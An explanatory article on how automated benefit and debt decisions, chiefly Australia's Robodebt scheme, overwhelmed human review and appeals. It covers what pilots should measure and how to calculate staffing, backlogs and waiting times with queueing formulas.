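# Human review and appeals overwhelmed by automated decisions, and how to plan capacity for them

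## How automated decisions reach human reviewers

Public bodies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, who owes money to the state and who may enter a country. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or prepares so fully that an official only confirms it. The software can be simple. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to human oversight of public benefits in the United States, treats machine-learning models and programs that merely compare two sets of records as one problem, because both can harm many people at once and are hard to contest.

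People who think an automated decision is wrong can usually ask a human to review it. In the United States, the law generally entitles a benefit claimant to a notice, reasons and a hearing before a human officer. The value of that entitlement depends on the agency's review capacity, meaning the hours of competent staff time available each week for calls, reviews and appeals. An agency that automates its decisions can multiply the number of people it writes to without adding staff to answer them. Two failures are especially well documented. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued welfare debts based on tax-office income figures that software had spread evenly over a person's time in a job. Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused large numbers of people on unemployment insurance of fraud, and litigation has left the state liable for $75 million.

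### One case, from data match to refund

In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), Richard Glenn described the case of a woman he called Ms D. Glenn was then Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Centrelink is the country's benefits service, then run by the Department of Human Services (now Services Australia). Glenn wrote six years before a Royal Commission reported on Robodebt, and his description of the process has proved more reliable than his view that the debts were accurate based on the information the department held.

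In the 2014–15 financial year, Ms D did casual work for three employers and received unemployment benefit at varying rates. Her case began when data-matching software compared the earnings on her Centrelink record with the income her employers had reported to the tax office, found a difference and raised a flag, a signal that a case may be wrong, fraudulent or in need of checking. No official takes part in the matching, and it had long produced more discrepancies than staff could investigate. Before the department automated its letters, it found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk.

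On 29 September 2016 Ms D received a letter about the difference, sent by software. A notice is any message that tells a person of a suspected problem or a decision, but a first letter like hers only asks for information and is not yet a debt notice. If she had not responded, software would also have sent a reminder and then the debt notice. The pace at this stage depends on a deadline in the program, which gave people 21 days to respond.

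The work then passed to Ms D. She had payslips and a diary of her hours, but she could not see how to enter her earnings fortnight by fortnight. She accepted the tax-office figures, and the software averaged them and calculated a debt of A$2,203.24. Other people telephoned, including a man whom Glenn called Mr J. He made three calls, lasting more than 47 minutes, 20 minutes and about 30 minutes, over a debt of A$92.28 that the department later removed. People who reply in writing need time to find old records. For callers, the time spent in the queue and in conversation depends on how many trained staff are answering calls.

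Human review is an official's check of a case, before or after the automated decision takes effect, without a formal appeal. Ms D asked online for a reassessment on 3 November. By her account, she learned by text message at two o'clock the next morning that the decision stood, so it is doubtful that anyone had looked at her case. She handed in her payslips at a service centre on 9 November and asked again on 14 November. This time a "subject matter expert" recalculated the debt from her actual earnings and cut it to A$332.21. Agency instructions on the freedom-of-information site Right to Know define this expert as a skilled officer, independent of the original decision, who explains that decision to the person. The pace of such a review depends on how long it takes someone to read the payslips.

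In an internal review, another official of the same agency reconsiders a decision at the person's request. This is the first stage of an appeal, a formal challenge that then goes to an independent tribunal or court. In Australia, a senior official called an authorised review officer does this work. Ms D's reviewer agreed with the lower figure on 8 December, ten weeks after the first letter. The agency's target for a formal review is 49 days (Services Australia, 2022). Review is free, and people can request it online, at a service centre or on their usual payment line (Services Australia, 2025), so some requests wait in the same telephone queue as other enquiries. Small clerical tasks also add time. Services Australia instructs staff who receive a request for an explanation to check the person's records in the appeals system one by one, to see whether somebody has already explained or reviewed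 the same decision. British reviews take even longer. Internal review of a Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit, took 79 days on average in early 2026, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*.

Services Australia allows one formal internal review of a decision, and a person who still disagrees may apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. The tribunal requires the internal review first, according to its page *We can review a range of decisions made by Services Australia*. A tribunal's pace depends on how many days it sits and how many cases it finishes each day. *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (2026), by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, examines both for British tribunals, where panels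 often include experts in medicine or disability alongside a judge. Social security and immigration tribunals there now finish about half as many cases per sitting day as in the early 2010s, though the IFS could not rule out that the cases have become more complex.

Courts are the last stage of review, and their role is narrower. Australia's Federal Court hears only questions of law in these cases and, unlike the earlier stages, is not free (Queensland Law Handbook, 2023). Judges and lawyers do the work, and the court sets the timetable.

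Once a decision is found to be wrong, staff have to correct the record, call off any debt collector and repay what the agency has taken. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five points at which a challenge to an automated decision can fail: the person receives no reasons, receives reasons but no evidence to test them, has evidence but no forum to take it to, finds a forum without clear standards, or wins but gets no correction. A refund that never arrives is an example of the last failure, and an agency that counts only decided appeals will not notice it.

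### Why the later stages stay slow

Once an agency has built the software, making one more match or sending one more letter costs almost nothing, but handling one more phone call, set of payslips or hearing costs about as much as the one before. This difference is why automated decisions outpace human review. Even software that makes few errors will overwhelm reviewers if it sends enough letters, because people also call about correct ones.

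The older manual process hid the problem because the same officers opened the cases and were responsible for them. A department that could investigate 20,000 discrepancies a year troubled only about that many people, a limit that automated notices remove.

Software can also take over part of the later work. The Australian system accepted some of the information people entered, within tolerances the department had set, without an official looking at it, and passed doubtful entries to a compliance officer. This saves staff time, but the remaining cases are likely to be harder and take longer each. Automation can create work too. Two years before the Ms D report, the Ombudsman's office had warned that people moved to online services often make further contact because they struggle to log in or want to find out what has happened to a claim. Glenn concluded that the department had underestimated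 how difficult its online system was and how many calls and visits would follow.

When cases arrive faster than people can decide them, the undecided cases build up into a backlog. The tribunal that hears benefit appeals in Great Britain received 46,000 appeals between April and June 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier, and cleared 31,000, 9 per cent more, according to the government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). By the end of June 129,000 cases were open, 63 per cent more than a year before, although the statisticians suspect an overcount of about 5,000. Cases cleared in that quarter had taken 37 weeks on average. These figures cover every kind of benefit decision, whether or not software had a part in it, so they show how human reviewers cope with a surge in cases but don't measure the harm automation does.

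### Review before a decision and appeal after it

When a person first looks at a case matters as much as how many reviewers there are. In the manual Australian process, an officer asked the claimant for payslips, wrote to the employer under legal powers if none came, entered the earnings fortnight by fortnight, and only then raised a debt. Officers averaged annual income only as a last resort. The automated process could raise a debt before collecting payslips, which left much of the checking to be done afterwards, and only if the claimant asked for it.

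A shortage of reviewers has different effects depending on whether review comes before or after a decision takes effect. When reviewers must approve a case first, a shortage delays the decision, and the delay shows up in the agency's own results. When review comes afterward, the agency's figures look good while the person carries the debt. The workload from appeals is also harder to predict. An agency knows how many flags it sends to its reviewers each week and can send fewer, but appeals arrive weeks or months later, in numbers that depend on how many people understand the notice, find out how to object and have the strength to do so.

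Officials misread the appeal rate, which is the share of decisions that people appeal. The rate means little unless the reader knows what the appeals are divided by. For special educational needs in England, the Institute for Fiscal Studies divided appeals by all initial requests for an assessment and got 18.1 per cent. For asylum, it divided appeals by refusals, and the result has at times exceeded 100 per cent because the appeal figures cover a wider set of cases than the refusal figures.

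The overturn rate is the share of reviewed or appealed decisions that the reviewer or tribunal changes. In the British benefit figures for spring 2026, it was 60 per cent of the 20,000 cases that went to a hearing, or about 12,000 decisions. Those were two fifths of all the cases cleared in the quarter. The overturn rate is not the error rate for all benefit decisions, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and internal review has already filtered the cases that reach the tribunal.

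Suppose an agency sends 10,000 debt notices, 400 people appeal and 240 of them win. The appeal rate is 4 per cent and the overturn rate is 60 per cent. Even if the tribunal decided every appeal correctly, the agency knows only that between 240 and 9,840 notices were wrong, because the other 9,600 people never appealed.

### Four signs of overload

Long queues are the most familiar sign of overloaded review. Callers wait, the backlog grows, and the average age of a case rises. Managers usually have these figures, and newspapers print them. The other three signs are hurried approval, people giving up, and decisions taking effect unchecked, and each can make the queue shorter.

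Hurried approval occurs when reviewers have too many cases to examine any of them properly, so they confirm what the software proposes. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that human oversight can mean as little as saying yes or no to a recommendation, and they report that hearing officers often defer to the software. Hurried approval looks like good performance in the statistics, because reviewers clear more cases per week and waiting times fall. The overturn rate at internal review also falls, because reviewers who have no time to find errors change fewer decisions, and a manager may take this as proof that the decisions have improved.

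People who give up are even less visible in the records. Clarifying a notice in the United States can take several calls lasting hours, with no guarantee of reaching a person, and the IFS notes that tribunal delays may discourage some people from appealing at all. One of Glenn's complainants, Ms C, had agreed to pay A$500 at once and A$80 a week towards a debt of A$4,386.09. She told his office that stress and anxiety had made her stop dealing with Centrelink. A manual reassessment later reduced the debt to A$507.55. Each person who drops out lowers the appeal rate, and a low appeal rate is easily mistaken for satisfaction. Complaint figures can mislead too. The department told Glenn that complaints about the system equalled less than one per cent of the letters it had sent. But it did not record requests for reassessment as complaints, and the Ombudsman's office received 1,563 approaches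 about Centrelink in January 2017, up from 835 the previous July.

Decisions that take effect without a check never enter a review queue. When a person did not answer the Australian letters, the software applied the averaged income, calculated the debt and sent the notice. A woman Glenn called Ms G learned of her debt a few days before she gave birth, and could not deal with it for five weeks because the baby was ill. By then the department had automatically passed the debt to a collection agency. After an official looked at her payslips, the debt fell from A$2,914.20 to A$610.07. If she had simply paid, the original debt would have been counted as correctly raised and recovered. The department had not modelled how many debts were too high or too low. Glenn suggested that it test a sizeable sample, including the debts of people who had never replied, whom appeal and overturn rates do not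 cover.

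## Robodebt and what a pilot should measure

Before Ms D received her letter, the department had tested its new approach on smaller groups for more than a year. It ran a pilot in 2015, had officers work through 100,000 cases by hand from July 2015, and released about 1,000 cases into the online system in July 2016. These trials gave managers a poor idea of what would follow the full rollout in September 2016. People who responded in 2015 spoke to an official, whereas the full system sent people to a website.

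Robodebt is the popular name for the whole programme, which ran in several versions under different names from early 2015 to late 2019, according to Services Australia. Glenn investigated it in early 2017, while the department was still planning to expand it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, began after the scheme had ended and took evidence from 115 witnesses. In her overview chapter, available in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

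### From 20,000 cases a year to 783,000

Since 2010–11 the department had been able to store the discrepancies that its officers had no time to investigate. In February 2015 it proposed to go through all of them. The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The government included it in the May 2015 budget, in a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The department later estimated that it would carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, or about 15,000 a week, compared with fewer than 400 a week under the manual process.

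The savings depended on officials doing less in each case. The department would automate the letters and calculations, and stop using its legal powers to get pay records from employers. Holmes also pointed out a flaw in the estimated value of the old discrepancies. Officers had already investigated the most suspicious cases from each past year, which had probably yielded most of the money. Many of the new letters would therefore concern small or doubtful debts, which can take as long to explain on the telephone as large ones.

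In 2014, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations about the proposal going forward without testing, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023).

### How income averaging works

Australia's unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Tax records usually show only a total for the year or for the time the person held a job. Income averaging divides that total evenly across the fortnights, as if the person had earned the same amount in each.

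Suppose a woman earns A$800 a fortnight for half the financial year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half, earning nothing. Her employer reports A$10,400 for the whole year. The software divides this by 26 and gets A$400 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work. In 2017 a single person without children lost 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254 a fortnight, and 60 cents for each dollar above that, according to the notes to a Senate committee's report on the Parliament of Australia website. At those rates, an income of A$400 reduces the benefit by A$162.60. Over the 13 fortnights she claimed, the software calculates an overpayment of A$2,113.80, although she owes nothing.

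Averaging can also make a debt too small. Suppose the same woman had drawn the full benefit all year and declared none of her wages. Her true overpayment would be A$402.60 in each of the 13 fortnights she worked, or A$5,233.80 in total. Averaging gives her the A$104 allowance and the lower 50-cent rate 26 times instead of 13, so the debt comes to A$4,227.60. Because errors in both directions partly cancel out, the average debt across thousands of people can look reasonable even when most individual debts are wrong.

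The result also depends on the dates of employment. The software spread income over the period the employer reported to the tax office. This was often the whole financial year, even when the job had lasted only a few months. Ms H, one of Glenn's complainants, left an employer in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there for all of 2010–11. She received a debt notice for A$5,874.53, which an official eventually reduced to zero. The department had confirmed her leaving date with the employer in December 2010, and the record was still on her file.

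### How fact-finding moved to recipients

Averaging had been a last resort for officers. Under the new system, an averaged figure stood unless the recipient could disprove it.

Many people no longer had the records to do so. The department was asking about earnings from as long as six years earlier, while its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, including the former employer of Mr S, a casual security guard. He told Glenn's office that Centrelink had refused his bank statements, although the department's policy was to accept them when nothing better was available. His debt of A$3,777.43 later fell to zero. Glenn considered it unfair to expect people to collect evidence several years old when they lacked the department's power to demand it.

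The shift matters to planners because the work recipients cannot do comes back to the agency. When an officer wrote to an employer for payroll records, the department could count the time it took. Once recipients had to find the records, the department no longer planned for that work, but it had to handle the telephone calls, visits and requests for reassessment that resulted. Ms M had at least eight contacts with Centrelink in three months over a debt of A$533.33 and was still waiting for an internal review after the last one. In Glenn's view, it would have been more efficient for a trained compliance officer to take on her case at the start.

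### What the 2015 pilot tested

The pilot covered 2,600 people in two phases. In the first, the department randomly chose 1,000 people it had recorded as having debts for 2010–11. At one site, staff had the averaged figures ready before the person called, and at the other they worked them out during the call. The second phase covered 1,600 people from several risk categories and three financial years. Contact-centre staff calculated the simpler debts during the call and passed the harder ones to a processing team.

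The department learned from this how to organise telephone work and whether people would accept the tax-office figures, but not whether they could complete the process alone on a website, which it intended to ask them to do.

About 70 per cent of the cases ended in a debt, and the average debt was A$2,546.21. Forty per cent of people got in touch after the first letter, and half of those chose to go ahead with the tax-office figures. Ten per cent contacted the department to discuss the outcome. There were 45 appeals, a below-normal rate of about 2 per cent.

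If 40 per cent of people responded, the planned system would average the income of the other 60 per cent. Adding the people who accepted the tax-office figures brings the share to about 80 per cent. The full system produced a similar share. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people in the online system, or 76 per cent, had debts based on averaging, according to departmental figures that Holmes cited. That percentage implies a total of about 131,000 people, close to the number who had received debt notices, so the 76 per cent is probably a share of people with debts, not of everyone who received a first letter.

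The pilot also gave a rough forecast of the workload. At its rates, about 313,000 of 783,000 people (40 per cent) would get in touch after a letter, and about 78,000 (10 per cent) would want to discuss the result. To work out how many staff it needed, the department also had to know how long each conversation took. The pilot results Glenn listed include no call lengths or staff hours.

Most of the appeals were unfinished, so the low appeal rate was less reassuring than it looked. Nine people had withdrawn after staff explained the decision to them, and review officers had decided only eight of the 27 cases that had reached them. They changed seven of the eight, reducing or otherwise varying five debts and setting two aside. Most of the changes corrected slight miscalculations, and eight cases are too few to give a useful overturn rate. But in two of the cases, the department already held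 the information that changed the result, which was a good reason to check some of the debts that nobody had appealed.

The pilot also came too late to shape the decision. Glenn understood that the department had run it before asking the government for approval, but a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme puts the start of the pilot in April 2015. Officials had already drafted the proposal for Cabinet by 3 March. The pilot's final report is dated 25 August, more than three months after the budget and eight weeks after officers started on the next 100,000 cases.

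### Why the later trials misled managers

In the interim stage, which began on 1 July 2015, the first letter asked people to call the compliance team within 21 days. Officers no longer sent formal legal notices or wrote to employers for pay records. If someone did not call, or gave incomplete information, an officer averaged the tax-office income by hand.

Glenn thought managers had overlooked two differences between this stage and the online system. Everyone who responded had spoken to a compliance officer, who could listen to an explanation, judge whether it made sense and enter the figures. The 100,000 cases were also generally riskier than those left for the online system. An agency that starts with its strongest cases will get its best results first, so the later letters may have gone to a larger proportion of people who owed nothing.

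| Stage | Number of cases | Which cases | How people responded | If they did not respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual process | About 20,000 a year | Highest risk | To a compliance officer | Officer asked the employer; averaging as a last resort |
| Pilot, 2015 | 2,600 | Random samples, partly by risk category | By telephone, to staff | Debt based on tax-office figures |
| Interim stage, from July 2015 | 100,000 | Next-highest risk | By telephone, to a compliance officer | Officer averaged the income |
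| Limited release, July 2016 | About 1,000 | Income discrepancies | Online | Software averaged the income |
| Full rollout, from September 2016 | 783,000 planned for 2016–17 | All that remained | Online, with no helpline number in the letter until January 2017 | Software averaged the income |

The limited release of July 2016 was the only trial in which people had to use the website, and it was too small to strain a telephone service. At the pilot's contact rate, 1,000 letters would have produced about 400 callers. At the same rate, the full rollout's 20,000 notifications a week would have produced about 8,000 callers a week.

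Holmes found that nobody had properly evaluated the pilot or the interim stage before the full rollout, and that many faults remained. The system sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared. It counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name, and it treated certain allowances wrongly. The department had not tested the screens with users but planned to do so in 2017. A redesign team tested them with 26 people that February, and Glenn judged the new version easier to use. A test that small would have delayed the first letters very little. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that new programmes include testing focused on recipients, and that managers consult front-line staff during design.

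### 20,000 first letters a week

The "20,000 a week" figure almost certainly refers to first letters, not debt notices, which were fewer. According to Glenn, 126,571 people received debt notices under the online system in 2016, or about 8,000 a week if nearly all the notices went out in the last sixteen weeks of the year. These people were only 8 per cent of those who received debt notices from the department that year, but many others wrongly believed that their debts came from the new system and complained to the Ombudsman about it. Planners therefore have to allow for enquiries from people whom a new system has not affected.

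Confusing the two kinds of letter also led to a dispute about errors. In about 20 per cent of cases, a person who received a first letter explained the discrepancy and turned out to owe nothing, and critics called this the error rate. Glenn objected that asking about a discrepancy is not the same as claiming a debt, and that the share had been similar under the manual process, between 17 and 26 per cent in 2007–10. He was right that this was not an error rate. But the figure leaves out everyone who owed nothing and never replied, so it is not evidence that the other 80 per cent of cases were sound.

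#### Calls to the wrong number

Until 20 January 2017, the first letters omitted the compliance helpline's number. At a briefing that month, Glenn's office recommended adding it. Holmes later found that staff had left it out on purpose, drawing on "behavioural insights", so that people would have to respond online.

People telephoned anyway. Some called Centrelink's general lines, where they waited longer than they would have on the helpline and often reached staff who knew little about the new system. Others rang the complaints unit or went to a service centre. Staff had instructions to send people to the website first, and many records carried a note repeating this. In January 2017 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported on a leaked memo with instructions not to process debt disputes in person. The Senate committee's notes on the Parliament of Australia website cite that report.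 People sent back to a website they have already failed to use will probably call again, so sending them there likely added to the queues.

Glenn described the waits as long but gave no average. He also did not count blocked calls, where the caller hears an engaged tone and never joins the queue. Helpline figures alone would still have left out much of the demand, because many people who needed the helpline did not have its number.

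#### Temporary staff and slow reassessments

The department recruited staff and moved others from elsewhere, but Glenn found that it had put too few of them on the telephones. Specialist compliance teams received the more detailed training, while front-line staff mostly received messages about where to direct people. As the online system failed, the department brought in many short-term contract and labour-hire workers to deal with enquiries. Holmes gave their cost as one reason the department never achieved the promised savings. It had also overestimated the number and size of the debts.

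Ms B's reassessment took three days in December 2016, but Ms H and Ms C each waited 76 days for theirs, until the middle of January. In both 76-day cases, an officer had wrongly marked the work as complete, and a debt collector demanded the full amount while the person was waiting. A case can therefore leave the official backlog while the person is still waiting for an answer. These examples come from complaints, so they don't show how long most people waited.

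In early 2017 the department began sending first letters by registered post, to make sure people received them. The number of new cases then fell, because Australia Post could process only 10,000 registered letters a week. This was the scheme's first weekly limit, and it was unrelated to how many staff were available to answer recipients.

### Whether the debts were accurate and lawful

Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it made each decision. He reasoned that officials must decide on the best information they have and can decide again if more arrives. He had also examined the software's rules and was satisfied that it calculated correctly when people entered their earnings correctly.

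This argument is flawed because averaged income is a guess at what someone earned each fortnight, so a debt based on it can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. In five of the case studies in Glenn's own report, debts totalling A$16,211 fell to A$1,210 after reassessment. People who complain are not typical, but these reductions were too large to dismiss without checking a representative sample of debts. Glenn also quoted the department's guidelines, which warned that averaging could give wrong results when income varied and that a debt needed supporting evidence.

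Under the Social Security Act, benefits depend on actual fortnightly income, so an overpayment has to be traced to particular fortnights. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, a separate department responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging income might be inconsistent with the Act. The proposal put to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal later set aside some debts based on averaging for lack of evidence. According to Holmes, the Department of Human Services corrected those cases but went on averaging. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

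In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions, said that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady over the whole period. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based only on tax-office figures. The Federal Court then made a declaration to similar effect in a case called Amato, and the government later refunded or cancelled the debts.

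Holmes criticised the Ombudsman's office for its part in this. The office had asked for the earlier legal advice and received the 2014 opinion, along with an explanation from the Department of Social Services that was untrue and, in her view, made no sense. It then decided not to question in its report whether averaging was lawful, and it accepted a good deal of input on the report from employees of the department it was investigating. Ministers later cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal. The office raised its concerns again in 2018, but the department persuaded it to leave them out of its 2019 follow-up report.

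More staff would not have made Robodebt's income averaging lawful, though an official who read only Glenn's report could have concluded that the scheme needed clearer letters and more people on the helpline. In the interim stage, officers worked on 100,000 cases by hand, and they still averaged the income of people who did not reply. Even if the department had answered every call at once in 2016, people who never called would have received the same debts. A reviewer could have confirmed that the software had divided the income correctly without having any evidence of what the person earned in any fortnight. Extra staff could have fixed this only by doing work the department had given up, such as getting payroll records from employers. At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, 783,000 cases would have taken 39 years.

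### What a pilot must record

A pilot cannot show that a method is lawful, so an agency needs written legal advice before it starts. The pilot should then use the same letters, website and telephone support as the full system, on a similar mix of strong and weak cases. It should stay open until officials have decided the last reviews and appeals. The agency needs to record:

- The number of first letters, reminders and debt notices, each counted separately and with its date.
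- The share of people who do not reply. Staff should trace a random sample of them to find out whether the letter arrived and whether they understood it.
- Every contact about a case, including calls to general lines, visits to service centres and complaints. The records should link repeat contacts by the same person, so that eight calls from one person do not look like one call each from eight people.
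- Waiting times, the number of callers who hang up, and the number who hear an engaged tone.
- The staff time spent on each call, reassessment, review and appeal. Dividing the total by the number of notices gives the hours per notice, the average staff time that one notice eventually causes. The agency should also record the time taken by the longest cases, because a few of them can use up a large share of the total.
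- The share of people who finish online without help, and the screen at which the others stop.
- The time and money that people spend on finding old records, and how often they cannot get them.
- The share of decisions that rest on an estimate, with no evidence for the period in question.
- The correct amount of the debt in a random sample of cases, including people who never replied and people who paid without objecting. Officials should obtain actual pay records for these cases and report debts that were too high separately from those that were too low.
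- Requests for reassessment, internal reviews and appeals, with their results, the time each took and the number still undecided.
- Software faults, the number of people each one affected, and the date on which staff fixed it.
- All of these results for each level of risk, so that planners can estimate what will happen when the system reaches weaker cases.

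## Calculating staff, backlogs and waiting times

A planner with good pilot records can use a few lines of arithmetic to work out how many officers an expansion needs. Wisconsin's courts have planned this way since 1980. The method usually goes wrong when a planner leaves out a stage or relies on figures from before the expansion.

### Hours per notice

To calculate the staff hours per notice, the planner multiplies the share of notices that reach each stage by the staff time spent there, then adds the results. In the invented example below, 40 per cent of recipients phone, making an average of 1.5 calls of 15 minutes each. Thirty per cent need a human review, 5 per cent ask for an internal review and 1 per cent go to a tribunal. The ten hours at the tribunal stage cover only the agency's work on the case.

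| Stage | Share of notices | Staff time for each | Hours per notice | Officers for 10,000 notices a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 40% | 1.5 calls of 0.25 hours | 0.15 | 60 |
| Human review | 30% | 1.5 hours | 0.45 | 180 |
| Internal review | 5% | 4 hours | 0.20 | 80 |
| Tribunal | 1% | 10 hours | 0.10 | 40 |
| Total | | | 0.90 | 360 |

The shares overlap because the same person may phone, have a review and then appeal. About 1 per cent of notices lead to a tribunal case, but these cases take a ninth of the hours. If the share rose to 2 per cent, the agency would need another 40 officers.

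Courts call the equivalent figure a case weight. For the National Center for State Courts' *Wisconsin Judicial Needs Assessment Study* (2026), judges and court commissioners recorded their working time in five-minute steps for four weeks in autumn 2025, with 99 per cent taking part. The researchers used these records to calculate the average minutes per case for each type of case.

A benefits agency could copy this method, but only while its intake is steady. Suppose its intake rises from 500 notices a week to 10,000. In the first month, its tribunal staff are still working on appeals against the older notices, which take about 50 hours a week. Dividing those 50 hours by 10,000 gives 0.005 hours per notice, when the true figure is 0.10. The planner should follow one group of notices until the last appeal ends, or divide each stage's hours by the number of notices that led to them.

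Hours per notice also change over time. In Wisconsin, the time per case rose for nearly all case types, even those with fewer filings. At HMRC, the British tax authority, the average call took advisers 11 minutes 24 seconds in 2019–20 and 13 minutes 48 seconds in 2022–23, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC customer service* (2024). Advisers answered 22 per cent fewer calls over that period, but their total time on calls fell by only 6 per cent. If a new website removes a fifth of calls, the workload may therefore fall by much less.

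### From hours to officers

The number of officers needed equals the number of notices per week times the hours each notice takes, divided by each officer's productive hours per week. Productive hours are the hours left for cases after leave, training, meetings and other duties. The example uses 25 productive hours per week.

Montana courts' *District Court Judicial Officer Model* starts with 101,760 working minutes a year for each judge in the state's 1st District. It subtracts 12,920 for duties unrelated to cases and 1,170 for travel, which leaves 87,670, or about 28 hours a week averaged over the whole year. The district's cases need 412,268 minutes, so it needs 4.7 judges. The Tennessee Comptroller describes similar deductions in that state, including a 30-minute lunch break. An agency that skipped these deductions and counted a full 37.5-hour week would need about a third more people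 than it hired.

At 0.9 hours each, 500 notices a week create 450 hours of work, which takes 18 officers. Ten thousand notices a week create 9,000 hours and take 360 officers. Both staffing figures assume that every productive hour goes to a case and that no case runs over. The staff use rate is the work arriving divided by review capacity, and planners normally aim for less than 100 per cent. At 85 per cent, the larger programme needs 424 officers.

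Reviewers' salaries are only part of the budget. Needels, Hock and colleagues examined 22 years of spending by American unemployment agencies in *Unemployment Insurance Administrative Costs Study* (2026). Processing the workload accounted for 51 per cent of costs, and staff time not tied to workload for another 27 per cent. Outside recessions, the agencies' costs tended to exceed their funding.

A correct calculation doesn't guarantee the money either. The U.S. Department of Labor calculates state funding for these agencies partly from the minutes each unit of work takes and the annual hours worked. Updating these inputs for the 2022 fiscal year raised the amount it requested, but Congress's appropriation did not follow the new figures. The department then had to lower the planning targets it had given the states.

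### How a backlog grows

Suppose the agency sends 10,000 notices a week with only 100 officers. Once every stage is running, this creates 9,000 hours of work a week, but the officers can supply only 2,500. The use rate is 360 per cent and the backlog grows by 6,500 hours a week. After ten weeks at that rate, it reaches 65,000 hours. Even if no further work arrived, the team would need 26 weeks to clear it.

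*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, puts the rule into a formula:

*next week's backlog = this week's backlog + work arriving − review capacity*

If the answer is below zero, the backlog is zero. The formula measures the backlog in hours, which is more useful than counting cases. A team that closes 300 short enquiries and leaves 100 tribunal cases untouched has fewer open files than before but may have more work to do.

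Planners use Little's law to convert the number of open cases into an average waiting time. The average number of cases in a system equals the average number arriving per week multiplied by the average number of weeks each one stays. In the example, 500 people a week ask for internal review. If reviews take seven weeks on average, the same as Australia's 49-day target, the agency will have about 3,500 open. If it has 7,000 open, the average is about fourteen weeks.

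*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that the law holds because anyone in a queue is also waiting. Suppose an official counts the open cases every evening for a year and adds up the counts. A colleague who adds up the days each person waited gets the same total. Dividing that total by the number of days gives the average queue length, and dividing it by the number of people gives the average wait.

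The law holds whether officers take the oldest case first or the newest, and whether or not arrivals are steady. Little also proved it for a limited period, such as a single quarter, that begins and ends with cases still open. But the calculation then includes only the waiting within that period. When a backlog is growing, much of the waiting is still to come, so the quarter's average wait will be too low as a forecast.

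Dividing the open cases by the number the agency clears each week forecasts a new applicant's wait better than the average time recent cases took. In June 2026, the British benefit tribunal had 129,000 open cases and was clearing 31,000 a quarter, so a new appeal at the back of the queue would wait about a year. Cases just cleared had taken an average of only 37 weeks because most of them had joined a shorter queue. An agency that tells new applicants how long recent cases took will therefore understate their wait whenever its backlog is growing.

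### Why waits rise steeply near full use

People wait even when staff can keep up on average, because cases don't arrive evenly. An officer whose reviews take an average of 1.5 hours may run out of cases on a quiet morning, but she can't save the unused time for the afternoon, when four arrive together. She can shorten the queue only in the working time that new cases don't take up. That is 20 per cent of her hours if new cases take up 80 per cent, but only 5 per cent if they take up 95 per cent.

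The simplest queueing model for one officer assumes that cases arrive independently and that most take a short time while a few take much longer. The average wait before a review starts is the average review length multiplied by the share of the officer's time that is busy, divided by the share that is spare. At 80 per cent busy, the wait is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 times the average review length. At 90 per cent it is 9 times, and at 95 per cent 19 times. For an officer whose reviews average 1.5 hours, the waits are 6, 13.5 and 28.5 working hours. Going from 90 to 95 per cent adds less than 6 per cent to her work but more than doubles the wait.

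Waits also depend on how much the length of the work varies. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use an established formula that covers this for a single queue:

*average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average time per case*

Here ρ is the use rate, and c² is the variance of the time per case divided by the square of its average. If every case takes the same time, c² is 0 and people wait half as long as in the simplest queue, where c² is 1.

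In the worked example, c² is about 2 if one officer takes every kind of task in the order it arrives. Waits are then about 50 per cent longer than in the simplest queue. The tribunal cases account for a ninth of the hours but about 40 per cent of this waiting, because everyone behind a ten-hour case must wait for it to finish. This is a good reason to give long cases to a separate team, although splitting the staff also has a disadvantage.

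#### What a shared pool changes

If ten officers each have their own queue, one can sit idle while a colleague has six cases waiting. A single shared queue prevents this. When officers are busy 90 per cent of the time, the average wait is nine times the average review time with separate queues, but only about two thirds of it with a shared queue. If reviews take an average of 1.5 hours, sharing a queue cuts the average wait from 13.5 hours to about one hour, with no extra staff.

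Larger pools can also run closer to full use. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, review a rule under which the number of spare staff grows with the square root of the workload:

*staff = workload + β × √workload*

The workload is the number of officers needed if every officer were busy all the time, and β is the safety margin the planner chooses. With β set at 1, a workload of 18 officers requires about 22 staff, who are busy 81 per cent of the time. A workload of 360 requires 379, who are busy 95 per cent of the time.

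This rule gives 379 officers, 45 fewer than the 424 in the example. But it allows only for random variation around a known average, and the planner may have the average wrong. If each notice turns out to cause 1.0 hour of work instead of 0.9, the programme needs 400 officers at full use. A team of 379 would then fall further behind every week, while a team of 424 could keep up until the figure passed 1.06 hours. This kind of error is the main reason for an 85 per cent target in a large agency.

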